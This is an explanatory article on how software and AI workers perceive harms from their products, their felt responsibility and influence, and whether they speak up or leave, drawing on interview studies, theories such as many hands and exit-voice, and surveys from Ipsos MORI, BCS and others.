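# How tech workers see the social responsibility of their work, and what they can do about it

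## Who builds software and AI, and what studies ask them

Tech workers are the people who design, build, test or manage software and AI systems, including software engineers, data scientists, AI researchers, designers, product managers and executives. Since the late 2010s, researchers have asked them whether they think their products harm anyone, whether they feel responsible for that harm, and whether they can change what their employer builds. Their answers help show how far the public can rely on people inside technology companies to catch problems before a product is released. The answers are hard to compare because researchers have asked different kinds of workers different questions, and because a junior engineer and a product manager make different decisions.

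### Who decides what

Microsoft alone employs more than 50,000 developers, according to *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of how much autonomy those developers would give to AI. Job titles vary between companies, but who decides what is fairly stable. Yoo, Watkins and colleagues (2026) describe these decisions role by role in *Building and Governing AI Systems*. They are social work scholars who want social workers to take such jobs, so they explain the roles to outsiders.

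A product manager decides which user problem the team works on next, the order in which it builds features, and whether a release had the intended result. Product managers usually have no formal authority over the engineers and designers, so they work by persuasion. Engineers judge what is feasible and how much work a change would take. This gives them power over what gets built, because a feature they say would take a lot of work often drops out of the plan without a formal decision. Designers choose the order of the screens and which options are already selected, and most people leave those defaults alone. User researchers choose whose experience to study. Data scientists choose the number used to measure success and the threshold at which a predictive system acts.

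AI researchers design and train the models. The term "AI practitioner" covers them and any other tech worker who works on AI systems. Executives and heads of units, whom *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025) calls "leaders", set the organisation's goals and the policies for reaching them.

### One feature, from proposal to release

Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020) use the example of a robot that helps care for elderly people in *Ethics in the Software Development Process*. Suppose the robot talks to patients by video. The first four rows below follow their scheme, which they call a stark simplification; the last row adds the release.

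| Step | The question | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Law and public policy | May robots look after old people at all? | Legislators and the public |
| Strategy | Should the company build one, and how will it make money? | Executives |
| Requirements | What should the robot do, where, and does it need video? | The project team, including the product manager |
| Implementation | Does the robot store the video, and in what form? | Engineers, with designers and data scientists |
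| Release | Is it ready, and what can wait for the next version? | The product manager, within limits set by executives |

By the time an engineer receives the task, other people have decided to build the robot, chosen its buyers and specified a camera. The engineer's remaining influence is narrow but real. The engineer may find a way to run the video without storing anything, which would protect the patient's privacy at no cost to the business. Gogoll and colleagues add that an engineer who suspects that everyone higher up has overlooked a serious issue has a duty to check, but they do not think the engineer should decide whether robots should care for old people.

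It is less clear who decides to release a product. Engineers and in-house ethicists tend to see the product manager as the gatekeeper who can hold it back. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 25 product managers and a survey of 303 people in product management roles about generative AI. The product managers described themselves instead as "guardrails" who uphold standards that leadership has set. One of them, under the pseudonym Peter, said that so many teams handle a product before it goes to market that he trusts his colleagues to have approved it already. Another pointed out that promotions depend on shipping. A company can therefore release a product without anyone feeling that they made the decision. Release also isn't final, because teams revise software continuously. They can argue that they will fix a problem in the next version,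 which people who build bridges can't do.

Coding assistants complicate the implementation row because they now write code. In an interview with bidt, a Bavarian institute for research on digital transformation, Gogoll argued that this makes the developer's responsibility more important, since an assistant can suggest code but cannot be held responsible for the code's effects on privacy or safety. If an assistant writes code that stores the video, and the engineer accepts it without noticing, nobody has weighed that choice. *AI-Native Product Management* (2026) proposes using AI further up the table, with AI versions of the product strategist and product designer working within boundaries that people set.

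### Concern, responsibility, influence, action

Studies of tech workers measure four things, and both researchers and journalists often slide from one to another.

An ethical concern is a worker's belief that a feature, product or business practice may harm users or society. Felt responsibility is how far workers think they are answerable for the effects. Felt influence is how far they believe they can change the decision. Action is what they then do, whether by voice (raising the concern to change something) or by exit (leaving or declining a job or project).

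An engineer can be very concerned about a harm and have no influence over it. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) reports an interview with a consultant whose client wanted a feature that rounded down the GPS coordinates of properties when checking whether they qualified for insurance. The rounding would have wrongly denied some people cover. The engineer, who had himself lost belongings in a flood, proposed that the software answer "maybe" for a property right on the boundary, and that someone then check it. The client told him that she did not care. His manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. A researcher who asked him only whether he had acted on his concern would record a yes and miss that the feature had not changed.

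Felt influence combines people's belief that they can argue for ethical practice with their belief that employers will respond. *Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (Padiyath, Guzdial and Ericson, 2025) presents a questionnaire for computing students that separates the two beliefs. The flood-insurance engineer was evidently able to argue, but the employer did not respond adequately. Training in how to raise a concern might improve people's ability to argue without changing how employers respond.

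Tech workers can also misjudge how much influence they have. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023) draws on interviews with 40 developers. They had some authority to intervene in the systems they worked on but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making. A developer who does not see a choice about data storage as an ethical one will not count it when a researcher asks about their influence.

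In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) distinguish what they measure more clearly than most surveys do. They asked 217 software practitioners separate questions about whether their employer's software had ethical issues, whether they had been able to intervene, whether they had told senior colleagues what they thought, and how often telling them had affected the final product. Even they did not ask whether respondents thought they were responsible for the harm.

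Felt responsibility is what researchers most easily assume rather than measure. In *People, Power and Technology*, Miller and Coldicutt (2019) wrote that people in tech have a strong sense of responsibility for what they create. They based this on a survey of 1,010 UK tech workers, commissioned by the British think tank Doteveryone, in which 79% agreed that it is important to consider the consequences for people and society when designing new technologies. A respondent could agree with that and still believe, as Peter did, that considering the consequences is somebody else's job.

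Action is also hard to measure, because many surveys ask what people would do rather than what they have done. Swiss Made Software's *ethics & technology trends* reported a survey in which 63% of participants said they would refuse morally questionable work. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) covered a survey by researchers in Oslo in which 74% of 421 developers said they would build a tool or feature restricting certain human freedoms or liberties. The samples differ, so the two figures do not directly contradict each other. It is also easier to refuse "questionable work" in the abstract than a specific task that may come with a justification, such as security.

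### No licence to lose

A doctor guilty of serious misconduct can lose the right to practise, and in many countries a licensed engineer must sign the plans for a bridge before construction starts. Licensing exists to protect the public, but it also lets professionals tell an employer that neither they nor any licensed replacement can approve the work. Software engineers can rarely say that. Most of them belong to no order or guild that governs their conduct, as freeCodeCamp's *Developer Ethics* notes, and no single code of ethics has been widely adopted.

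The best-known code of ethics comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing researchers and professionals. Under the code, they should reflect on the wider impacts of their work and support the public good. The ACM can expel a member who breaks it, but membership is voluntary, and an expelled engineer can keep working as before. The code binds employers only if they choose to adopt it.

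Gogoll and colleagues make a different criticism, that such codes would give little guidance even to an engineer who wanted to follow them. They cite a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, 73 of which name transparency as a principle. The documents agree on the word, but codes differ, or offer nothing, on how to apply a principle to a particular case. With the care robot, patient safety may be a reason to keep the video, while privacy is a reason to delete it, and a list containing both values does not rank them. The engineer can then pick the value that suits the plan or rely on gut feeling. In one experiment, telling developers to consider the ACM code had no observed effect on their decisions. Tech workers do not seem to expect much from voluntary promises either. In Miller and Coldicutt's survey, only 2% thought a voluntary commitment modelled on the Hippocratic oath was the most effective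 way to prevent harm, and the largest group chose government regulation.

A regulator or a large buyer can require a licensed professional to be accountable for work on software. Yoo and colleagues point out that NHS England requires both the makers of health software and the organisations that deploy it to name a Clinical Safety Officer, a senior clinician with current professional registration who is accountable for the system's safety documentation. The rule relies on clinicians' professional accountability because the software profession has no equivalent.

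### Responsible AI and the terms of employment

Many technology companies instead have responsible AI, meaning the policies, roles, tools and daily work by which a company tries to find and reduce harms from its AI systems. In practice, it may mean a review before launch, a test for bias, or a form that records where the training data came from. Some definitions are more abstract. Smith and colleagues define it as developing, deploying and governing AI in line with human values and societal norms, which is hard to test a product against. Of the people they surveyed, 77% said that lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like was a challenge for them or their team.

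Responsible AI mostly operates in the lower rows of the table. *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022), an article on Stack Overflow's blog, observed that companies often apply their AI principles while engineers are building a system, long after someone senior has decided to build it for a certain client or use. The staff responsible for the principles often have no power to refuse the client. Several companies also dissolved or sharply cut their AI ethics and trust and safety teams in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, according to Yoo and colleagues.

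How much a worker risks by objecting depends on ordinary terms of employment. Most American employees work at will, so their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Tech workers are often paid partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, in instalments over several years, and they forfeit any unvested shares if they leave early. Foreign engineers on an H-1B, an American visa for skilled workers, need an employer to keep it, and if they lose their job they have only a short time to find another or leave the country. Confidentiality agreements restrict what workers may tell outsiders. Precarity means depending on a job for income, health cover, a visa or unvested shares, and a well-paid engineer can be precarious in this sense. Unions might soften some of these terms, but KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) reports that they have little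 presence among Silicon Valley's white-collar workers.

### Why researchers began to ask, and who answers

Sociologists had studied engineers' outlook for decades, but interest in their views on harm grew with the "techlash", the public backlash against large technology companies in the late 2010s. Google employees petitioned against Project Maven, a contract to supply AI to the US defence department. In November 2018 an estimated 20,000 of the company's workers walked out, chiefly over its handling of sexual harassment. KQED's *'Time Is Up'* (2018) found that the workers' various complaints shared a grievance about power. Miller and Coldicutt said they ran a survey because chief executives dominated coverage of the industry and the people who build the products were largely unheard.

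Research on AI practitioners then grew quickly. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of responsible AI work in companies, including two from 2019 and 49 from 2024. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies, with 27 participants on average. Only two studies used controlled experiments. About 130 studies included participants from the United States, and nine included anyone from Asia. Most of this knowledge therefore comes from what fairly small groups of people, largely in Western countries, say about themselves.

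That leaves the evidence open to two biases. One is self-selection, which arises when people take part in a study because they care about its subject. Widder and colleagues looked for engineers who had had ethical concerns by advertising on Twitter, programming forums and channels devoted to software ethics, and 115 replied. They say their results cannot show how common any concern is, but such a sample is still good for their purpose, which was to learn what concerned engineers go through.

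Researchers have partial remedies for self-selection. The Microsoft study emailed a random sample of 8,000 developers, stratified by role, team and region, which controls who receives the questions but not who replies. For *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a survey of computer science students about their job searches, the researchers told participants that the purpose was to help computing educators, so that students indifferent to ethics would have less reason to stay away. Olson and colleagues paid members of an online survey panel, who may answer for the money whatever they think of the topic. The results then depend partly on who is in the panel. About a third of their respondents lived in Africa, partly because the researchers had set out to recruit more people from the Global South.

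Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Anonymity reduces it, and Olson and colleagues had another reason to promise anonymity, since they expected many participants to be under confidentiality agreements. The bias most obviously inflates reported concern and action, because few people like to tell a researcher that they saw a harm coming and did not mind. It may also lead people to understate their influence, since "there was nothing I could do" is the more comfortable answer for someone who built a harmful feature and kept quiet. A researcher cannot tell from a questionnaire alone whether that answer is true.

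## Theories of why concerned workers do or do not act

An engineer may build a harmful feature without objecting for at least four reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy. The engineer may not notice the harm. So many people may work on the feature that none of them feels responsible for it. The engineer may notice the harm and care about it but have no power to change anything. Or the engineer may not think the feature is wrong.

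| Explanation | What should help | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers do not notice harms | Training in how to spot them | Trained workers spot more harms but object no more often |
| Nobody feels responsible | A named owner for each decision | Named owners approve the same products as before |
| Workers lack power | Legal protection, unions, joint action | Workers with secure jobs keep as quiet as everyone else |
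| Workers do not share the concern | None of these would help much | Workers object far more once they have training, ownership or protection |

Several of these theories can be true in the same company, which makes them hard to test. An engineer on a work visa may learn to recognise a harm and still say nothing for fear of losing the job. If a training course doesn't change how engineers act, they may have already noticed the harm, or they may have noticed it for the first time and been afraid to speak.

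Workers who do not share a concern may disagree with it rather than be indifferent. An engineer, for example, may have thought hard about a military contract and concluded that it will save lives.

### Many hands

The idea that responsibility gets lost in large organisations comes from political theory. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for it. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. He rejected the usual answers of holding the people at the top responsible or holding everyone collectively responsible, and argued for asking what each person did.

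Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that people are responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped cause it, and if they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. He does not accept ignorance as an excuse from someone who should have known. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they did not choose what their options were, and they are still responsible for the one they took. By this standard, an engineer who accepts video-storing code from a coding assistant without reading it is partly responsible for that code.

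Thompson concedes that this has limits. Even if investigators find everyone whose mistakes contributed to an oil spill or a bank failure, the damage will exceed what those people could reasonably answer for. He therefore proposes naming overseers in advance to watch how the organisation works and change it where it is likely to fail. If they neglect that job, it is clear whom to blame. The overseers need to be independent, but they also need inside knowledge, which often comes from friendships with the people they oversee.

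The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea of many hands to computing in 1996 and found the problem at four levels: nobody in a company makes all the development decisions, separate groups write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and the hardware may be at fault. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updates her analysis for machine learning. There, different people may also define the task, choose the data, train the model, pick the best version and monitor it after release. Many teams start from a model that another company has already trained, which many people also worked on. A bias can enter with the data and grow when someone chooses between versions. Cooper and colleagues still consider tracing such harms a technical challenge that people can address.

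Machine learning also makes errors easier to excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that its developers expect to be 94% accurate. If it is that accurate, they can describe every misdiagnosed patient as part of the expected 6% error rate.

Thompson and Nissenbaum mainly ask whether outsiders can assign responsibility. Whether workers feel responsible is a separate, psychological question. Naming an owner for a problem settles who will take the blame. It may well make that person more careful, but it could also make everyone else less careful, because the problem is now officially someone else's.

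### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura proposed a theory of how people with ordinary moral standards come to violate them. He argued that people normally hold back because they would condemn themselves afterwards. He called the ways they avoid this self-condemnation "moral disengagement".

*AI virtues* (2020) applies the idea to people who build AI. They may justify a wrong as the means to a higher end, give it a harmless name, compare it with something worse, attribute it to a larger group, or avoid information about its consequences. Take the insurance feature that rounded down GPS coordinates. An engineer who wanted to build it in peace could call it a simplification, point out that other insurers turn down more people, and never ask how many homes lie near the boundary. (The actual engineer did none of this.)

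Bandura's theory complicates the table because some people may fail to notice a harm by avoiding information about it. They will truthfully tell a researcher that they did not notice it, but training may not help them much, because they have a reason not to look. *AI virtues* recommends prudence, a trained habit of noticing when one is avoiding such information, but people seem to have little reason to practise it on the projects they most want to finish.

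The theory also gives researchers a reason to doubt workers who say they were powerless. "My manager decides" may accurately describe the company and also be how an engineer avoids thinking about the feature. One way to find out is to give workers more power and see whether they use it.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The terms "exit" and "voice" come from the economist Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a study of how declining firms, organisations and states recover. He counted anything from grumbling to violent protest as voice. Voice takes more effort than exit, and people's use of it depends on how much influence they expect to have. If that applies to tech workers, those who expect no influence will tend to keep quiet however concerned they are.

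Exit (leaving) can weaken voice (objecting from within). Lowenstein (2025) retells Hirschman's example of a public school that gets worse. Affluent families move their children to private schools, and the school loses the parents whose complaints carried the most weight. Similarly, if the engineers who worry most about a product resign, fewer people remain to object to it. But a credible threat to resign can strengthen voice by making a manager listen.

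Loyalty affects whether concerned workers complain or leave. The management scholar Peter Cappelli, quoted in Penn Today's *How tech workers are fueling a new employee activism movement*, said that tech workers tie some of their identity to their employer's image and are hurt when it is tarnished. This gives them a reason to stay and complain, while someone less attached might just find another job.

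Hirschman had customers in mind. According to *Employee Voice Before Hirschman*, the economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff were the first to apply his theory to employees, in 1984, although people had been writing about employee voice for a century before him. *Hirschman and Voice* points out that scholars widely assume firms will respond when customers' preferences change, but whether employers and employees can cooperate at all is a central dispute in research on work. Applying the theory to employees therefore requires closer attention to power. An engineer who quits may lose health cover or the right to stay in the country, whereas a customer who changes phone company risks very little. In interviews, Widder and colleagues also found that engineers often lack the power to resolve their concerns.

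### Turning agency into a questionnaire

Whether workers speak up may depend on how much influence they expect to have, and the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index offers a way to measure that expectation. Padiyath and colleagues borrowed its approach from political science, where researchers ask people separately whether they feel able to take part in politics and whether they think the government would respond. The index includes ten agree-or-disagree statements about agency. Six concern personal effectiveness, such as whether respondents could communicate their views on ethical issues when working with others. Four concern "system responsiveness", such as whether workplaces have a process for handling reported concerns and whether workplaces act on those concerns.

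The wording is general, and one expert reviewer, who thought it too general, suggested asking separately about resistance from peers and from a supervisor. The researchers declined because they wanted to keep the index broadly usable. The difference matters a great deal if the obstacle is power, since a supervisor can usually do more harm to a career than a colleague can. In trial interviews, a student who had never had a computing internship agreed with a statement about workplaces based on experience in other jobs.

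Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues then tested the index in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025), using two samples of 474 and 464 people in the United States with an education in computing, more than half of them undergraduates. The final version has nine agency statements. It omits one saying that the respondent would promote an ethical practice even if it met with resistance, probably the statement closest to the situation that theories of inaction try to explain.

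The analysis of action covered 132 respondents with industry experience who had encountered an ethical concern at work. Those who had acted on it scored somewhat higher on both parts of the index. The standardised associations were 0.16 for personal effectiveness and 0.21 for system responsiveness, where 0 means no relationship. Acting included discussing the concern with a colleague, so the result is weak evidence that anyone changed a product. It is also unclear whether the higher scores came before or after acting, since people may become more confident after speaking up.

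Respondents who had taken an ethics course scored higher on personal effectiveness. They also scored higher on system responsiveness, although a university course cannot make employers more responsive. And they agreed more with techno-solutionist statements, such as that computing can solve any problem given enough resources. The courses may attract optimists or produce them. Either way, a high agency score reflects graduates' expectation that employers will listen, and that expectation may be wrong.

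### Students who care less to begin with

A model of how engineers develop a sense of duty to society provides evidence that some future tech workers do not share the concern. The Professional Social Responsibility Development Model, by the engineering education researchers Nathan Canney and Angela Bielefeldt, has three parts. Personal social awareness is a feeling of obligation to help others, apart from one's job. Professional development covers skills and the recognition that one's profession can help solve social problems. The two combine into professional connectedness, an obligation to help others because of one's professional skills. This obligation grows as people act on it and depends on what they have to give up to do so.

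Kreth, Schiff and colleagues (*Social responsibility attitudes among undergraduate computer science students*, 2022) adapted the model's questionnaire for students of all subjects. They used answers from 982 students at or near graduation from the Georgia Institute of Technology, including 184 in computing. Computing students averaged 4.84 out of 7 on professional connectedness, compared with 5.28 for the whole sample. They also scored below average on the other two parts, by smaller margins. Engineering students scored 0.36 points higher than computing students on professional connectedness, and science students 0.79 points higher, after adjusting for gender, ethnicity and whether students were the first in their family at university. Among computing students, men scored about half a point lower than women.

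This is some evidence of weaker concern, but computing students still scored above the midpoint of the scale. The questionnaire is also an awkward measure of concern about products, because many of the statements used to measure professional connectedness are about volunteering and community service. A student who would refuse to build surveillance software but has no interest in volunteering could score low. The analysis included only 8.9% of the students invited, all at one university. Major and background together explained about 12% of the variation in professional connectedness.

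A single survey at graduation also cannot show whether computing attracts less concerned students or makes them less concerned. *Linking personal and professional social responsibility development to microethics and macroethics* (Schiff, Logevall and colleagues, 2020) describes evidence from engineering for the second possibility. The sociologist Erin Cech followed engineering students at four universities and found that their concern for public welfare declined during their degrees, whatever their gender, ethnicity or family income. She suggested that engineering culture may teach students that technical work is separate from social questions and more important, that real engineering should be free of politics, and that people who do badly in society have not worked hard enough.

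Schiff and colleagues interviewed 21 second-year students at one university, most of them in engineering or computer science, and found that some treated social responsibility as a weekend project, or as something that would happen on its own later in their career. These students cared about other people but didn't connect this with their future work. If Cech is right about the cause, universities could change it, though probably not by adding one ethics course to a degree that otherwise teaches the opposite.

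### "Someone else will do it"

Even a concerned engineer who is free to refuse may think refusing is pointless because the employer will find a replacement. The effect of a refusal depends on how likely the employer is to refill the post and how long the work is delayed if it does.

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a feature will harm people for 24 months, from its planned launch until the company retires the product on a fixed date. If the engineer refuses and the company finds a replacement, the harm starts *d* months late. If it finds nobody, it drops the feature. Then:

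expected months of harm avoided = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × 24

With a 90% chance of a replacement and a delay of two months, the refusal avoids 1.8 + 2.4 = 4.2 months of harm on average, far less than 24. More than half of the 4.2 months comes from the 10% chance that the post stays empty. If the company would instead run the feature for 24 months whenever it launched, a delay would only postpone the harm, and the expected reduction would fall to 2.4 months.

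Now suppose the feature needs ten engineers and all ten refuse.

| Who refuses | Chance of filling every post | Delay if filled | Months of harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer; the company must hire | 90% | 2 months | 4.2 |
| One engineer; colleagues take over at once | 100% | None | 0 |
| Ten engineers; each post is a separate 90% chance | 35% | 2 months | 16.3 |
| Ten engineers; one contractor can replace them all, with a 90% chance | 90% | 2 months | 4.2 |

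Refusing together helps most when colleagues would otherwise cover for a lone objector. It helps much less when the company can replace the whole team at once. Where the company must hire for each post separately, ten refusals achieve about four times as much as one but put ten jobs at risk. Joint action may also have advantages that the formula omits, such as attracting publicity that deters potential replacements or making it harder to punish any one person.

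In practice, *p* and *d* vary with the labour market. Cappelli thought tech workers might feel freer to criticise their employers because their labour was in high demand. High demand means a lower *p* and a longer *d*. Layoffs raise *p* and shorten *d*, and coding assistants would do the same if they let the rest of a team cover for a missing engineer.

Whether refusing is the better choice also depends on what the engineer could achieve by staying. If arguing for a better design were certain to remove a quarter of the harm, staying would be worth six months, compared with 4.2 for refusing. If the engineer had only an even chance of winning the argument, staying would be worth three months, and refusing would be better. An engineer who overestimates their influence will therefore stay too long.

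Thompson rejects "someone else will do it" as an excuse, because every possible replacement could say the same, and then nobody would be responsible for anything that several people were willing to do. He counts a person's act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it had nobody else been available to do it. On his view, an engineer can be right that refusing would change nothing and still be responsible for building the feature.

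### Should engineers decide?

The theories so far treat inaction as a problem. But many people would say that engineers should usually build what managers ask for, and that a company would be worse if its engineers steered products by their own values.

The best argument for engineers using their own judgement is that they know things nobody else does, such as what a system stores and where it fails, often before any regulator has heard of it. Legislators are slow, and customers can't object to a harm they can't see. Engineers' choices also affect people whether or not they intend it, so their values enter the product even when they follow the specification. And if everyone may leave moral judgement to someone higher up, a few unscrupulous people at the top are enough for a company to do great harm.

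One argument against engineers acting on their own judgment is that nobody elected them. They are not a cross-section of the public (70% of the computing students in Kreth and colleagues' sample were men), and they disagree with one another. Some people who applaud engineers for refusing to build weapons might object if engineers refused to work on an abortion provider's website. Managers answer to owners and courts, and governments to voters, but an engineer who quietly alters a product answers to no one. Google's chief executive took roughly the managers' position in remarks reported by Fortune (2019). He saw much good in giving employees a voice, but said that the company makes decisions "which they may not agree with".

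The division of labour that Gogoll and colleagues drew for the care robot is a compromise in which engineers deliberate about ethics, but only within the part of the work they control. If a client wants birds kept off a property, the team might consider spikes, a falcon, high-pitched noise, or catching the birds and releasing them elsewhere, and should weigh how each would affect the birds and the neighbours. It should not decide whether anyone may keep birds off property at all. Likewise, Airbnb's effect on rents is a matter for business ethics and politics rather than for the developers of its booking page.

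This is sensible for the many harms that are oversights or side effects of careless design. It helps less when people higher up have seen the harm and decided to go ahead anyway, as the client did with the insurance feature. The engineer in that case has done the checking that Gogoll and colleagues ask for, but it has not stopped the feature.

The engineer could still refuse to take part, which is a more modest step than redesigning the product in secret. It is most modest when the company can easily find a replacement, because the refusal then keeps the engineer's conscience clear and overrides nobody. If the company can't find one, the refusal amounts to a veto, and the more effective it is, the stronger the objection that nobody elected the engineer. That objection is strongest where an elected government has considered the matter and allowed it. It is weaker where the law doesn't address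 the matter, because unelected managers are then deciding for the public too.

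## Surveys of tech workers about harm, responsibility and influence

Between 19% and 57% of tech workers say they have encountered something ethically troubling at work, depending on the survey. Much of that variation comes from differences in the questions researchers asked.

### How many workers see a problem

The polling company Ipsos MORI ran the survey behind Miller and Coldicutt's report online in February and March 2019. It chose the 1,010 respondents by their jobs, using the British government's definition of digital, data and technology roles, so the sample could include people from any part of the economy. It asked respondents whether anyone at their work had ever made a decision about a technology, from its design to its marketing, that they, the respondents, thought might be bad for people or society. Overall, 28% said yes, as did 59% of those working in AI.

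Among senior managers and executives, 47% said yes, more than twice the share of junior staff. They attend more of the meetings where people make such decisions. The question also didn't specify a time period, so a longer career gave them more chances to have seen something.

The harms respondents had in mind varied a lot. Some feared that a product would be addictive or put people out of work, while one complained that the company had released a product too quickly and without proper testing. All these answers count equally towards the 28%.

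Olson and colleagues got a much higher figure when they surveyed 217 practitioners in August 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 57% said their employer's software had ethical issues, although only 8% said it had several. The survey defined an ethical concern broadly, as any practice, decision or feature that might harm users or society. It also showed respondents a list of issues drawn from users' complaints in app reviews, such as poor accessibility and addiction, which probably reminded some of them of problems they would not otherwise have mentioned. When respondents described the issues in their own words, they mentioned privacy most often, followed by accessibility. An engineer whose app does not work with a screen reader could report that as an ethical issue in this survey without considering it a harmful decision, which is what Ipsos MORI asked about.

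Olson and colleagues also asked respondents whether their employer had ever wanted them to contribute to software they considered unethical, and 38% of those who answered said yes. Largely the same people answered both questions, so most of the drop from 57% to 38% must come from the difference between the questions.

In August 2023 BCS, the British professional body for IT, invited all its UK members to take an online survey, and 1,304 did. According to BCS's *Living with AI and emerging technologies*, 19% had faced an ethical challenge in their work over the past year, 69% had not, and 12% were unsure. BCS concluded that about a third of its members face ethical challenges each year, which is right only if everyone who was unsure had faced one. Tech Monitor described the 19% as people who had faced ethical challenges while deploying a high-stakes system, but BCS had asked about their work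 in general.

| Survey | What respondents had seen or faced | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCS, 2023 | An ethical challenge in their work | Past year | 19% |
| Miller and Coldicutt, 2019 | Decisions that could have negative consequences for people or society | Any time | 28% |
| Olson and colleagues, 2024–25 | A request to contribute to software they considered unethical | Time with one employer | 38% |
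| Olson and colleagues, 2024–25 | Ethical issues in the employer's software | Time with one employer | 57% |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. If every worker had a 19% chance of facing an ethical challenge each year, independently of other years, about 88% (1 − 0.81¹⁰) would face at least one in ten years. BCS similarly concluded that such challenges are virtually unavoidable over a career. Yet only 28% of Ipsos MORI's respondents had ever seen a decision they thought could do harm. Both figures could be right if the same people face challenges year after year, or if BCS members count many more things as ethical challenges.

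BCS's earlier research supports the second explanation. In 2018 BCS asked members whether they or their organisation had faced ethical dilemmas in the past year that they would be willing to share (the full wording is in its *Ethical Dilemmas Report*). The answers appear in *Real Life Ethical Dilemmas* (2019). Some concern products, such as a request to hide a product's known failures during a security assessment. Others are about colleagues who lied about their experience, racist managers or unlicensed software, and one member objected to organisations that call themselves agile when they are not. Some members ignored the time limit, including one who wrote about a job that had started 18 years earlier. Another had once worked for a computer company that sold machines to South Africa's apartheid government, and had kept quiet for fear that colleagues would lose their livelihoods too.

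Tech workers look much more positive when researchers ask about a whole company or industry. In the Ipsos MORI survey, 81% agreed that technology had on balance been good for society. Futurism reported a 2018 poll by Blind, an app where tech workers talk anonymously after signing up with a work email address. Two-thirds of participants thought their employer was making the world a better place. At Google the figure was 85%, in the same year that employees there protested against the company's military drone work. An employee can think that Google does more good than harm and still object to one of its contracts. The poll was voluntary, with from 57 participants at Tesla to 857 at Amazon, so the company figures are unreliable estimates.

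### The 53 people who left

Ipsos MORI asked the 287 people who had seen a potentially harmful decision what they did about it, and let them give more than one answer. About half (51%) had raised it with colleagues, 47% had raised it with a manager or the personnel department, and 29% had reported it to an external body. Eighteen percent had left the company as a result, and 10% had done nothing.

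In Miller and Coldicutt's survey, 28% of tech workers had seen such a decision, and 18% of those had left their company over it. Miller and Coldicutt multiply the two shares to get 5% of all tech workers, or 53 of 1,010 people. The same calculation for AI workers is 59% × 27%, or 16%. The AI workers who left are among those 53 people, so the sample included at most about 340 AI workers, and probably far fewer.

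The report describes these departures as "significant numbers" of skilled people leaving, and puts the cost to an employer at £30,000 each. But the question covered respondents' whole working lives. Losing 5% of technical staff over harmful products at some point in their careers is much less alarming for companies than losing 5% every year, which would be a serious problem.

The 5% could also be too low or too high. It could be too low because Ipsos MORI looked for people in technology roles, so the sample would not have included anyone who left the industry after a bad experience. It could be too high because someone who left partly over a product and partly for better pay could still say they had left because of the product.

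Other surveys have asked developers what they would do in hypothetical situations. Stack Overflow's *The 2018 Developer Survey Results are Live* (2018) announced the results of a survey that over 100,000 people took that January. Computer Weekly's *What would coders do in ethical grey areas?* reports that 58.5% said they would not write code for an unethical purpose, 36.6% said it would depend on what it was, and 4.8% said they would. Asked whether they would report unethical code, 46.5% said it would depend, 35.7% said they would report it only inside the organisation, about 13% said they would do so publicly, and 4.6% said they would not report it.

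Swiss Made Software asked developers a similar question, and 63% said they would refuse such work, while about a third said it depended on the job. The share who would refuse was about the same in 2019 and 2020. Two quite different groups of developers therefore gave similar answers when asked similar questions. The respondents to Olson and colleagues' survey were asked different questions and gave different answers.

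Consistent answers are not necessarily accurate predictions, though. Olson and colleagues could have helped check this, because 68 of their respondents said an employer had asked them to contribute to software they thought unethical. But the researchers did not ask how many had refused.

### Whether speaking up worked

In the Ipsos MORI survey, 79% of the people who had reported a concern, inside or outside their company, said it was resolved satisfactorily. Among those working in AI, the figure was 93%. Miller and Coldicutt treat this as a sign that internal processes often work where companies have them. This is surprising because engineers in interviews often describe trying and failing to resolve a concern.

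The AI figures are also odd in themselves. According to the survey, 27 of every 100 AI workers who had seen a potentially harmful decision left the company as a result. Even if all 100 had reported their concern, only 7 would have lacked a satisfactory resolution. So at least 20 of the 27 who left either reported nothing or said they were satisfied with the resolution.

There are some innocent explanations. The question about actions referred to the "occasion(s)" that respondents had mentioned, so a worker might have settled one concern at one company and quit another company over a different concern. Some may have regarded leaving as the resolution. A few people may also have answered without much thought, which would affect the results more in a small group.

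A worker can be satisfied even if the product stays the same. A manager may have explained, perhaps correctly, that the harm was less likely than the worker feared. Rank could matter too, since senior people were more likely to have seen a harmful decision, and an executive who objects to a feature can often have it changed. The 79% is best understood as the share of people reporting a concern who came away satisfied. It excludes anyone who kept quiet because they expected their objection to fail.

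Olson and colleagues asked more specific questions of the 123 people who had said their employer's software had ethical issues. Of these, 61% felt their opinions on ethical issues were valuable to the employer. A quarter could rarely or never intervene when they noticed an issue, and 19% rarely or never gave senior colleagues their view. 27% said that giving their view had rarely or never influenced the final product.

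Both surveys found that most people who speak up think it achieves something at least some of the time, which makes the 79% less likely to be a fluke. But neither survey checked what happened to the product, and workers may be more likely to remember the times they were persuasive.

Olson and colleagues asked about intervening only when workers said their software had ethical issues, which may even have made workers look less influential than they are. An engineer who had fixed every problem might say the software had no ethical issues, and so would not be asked about intervening.

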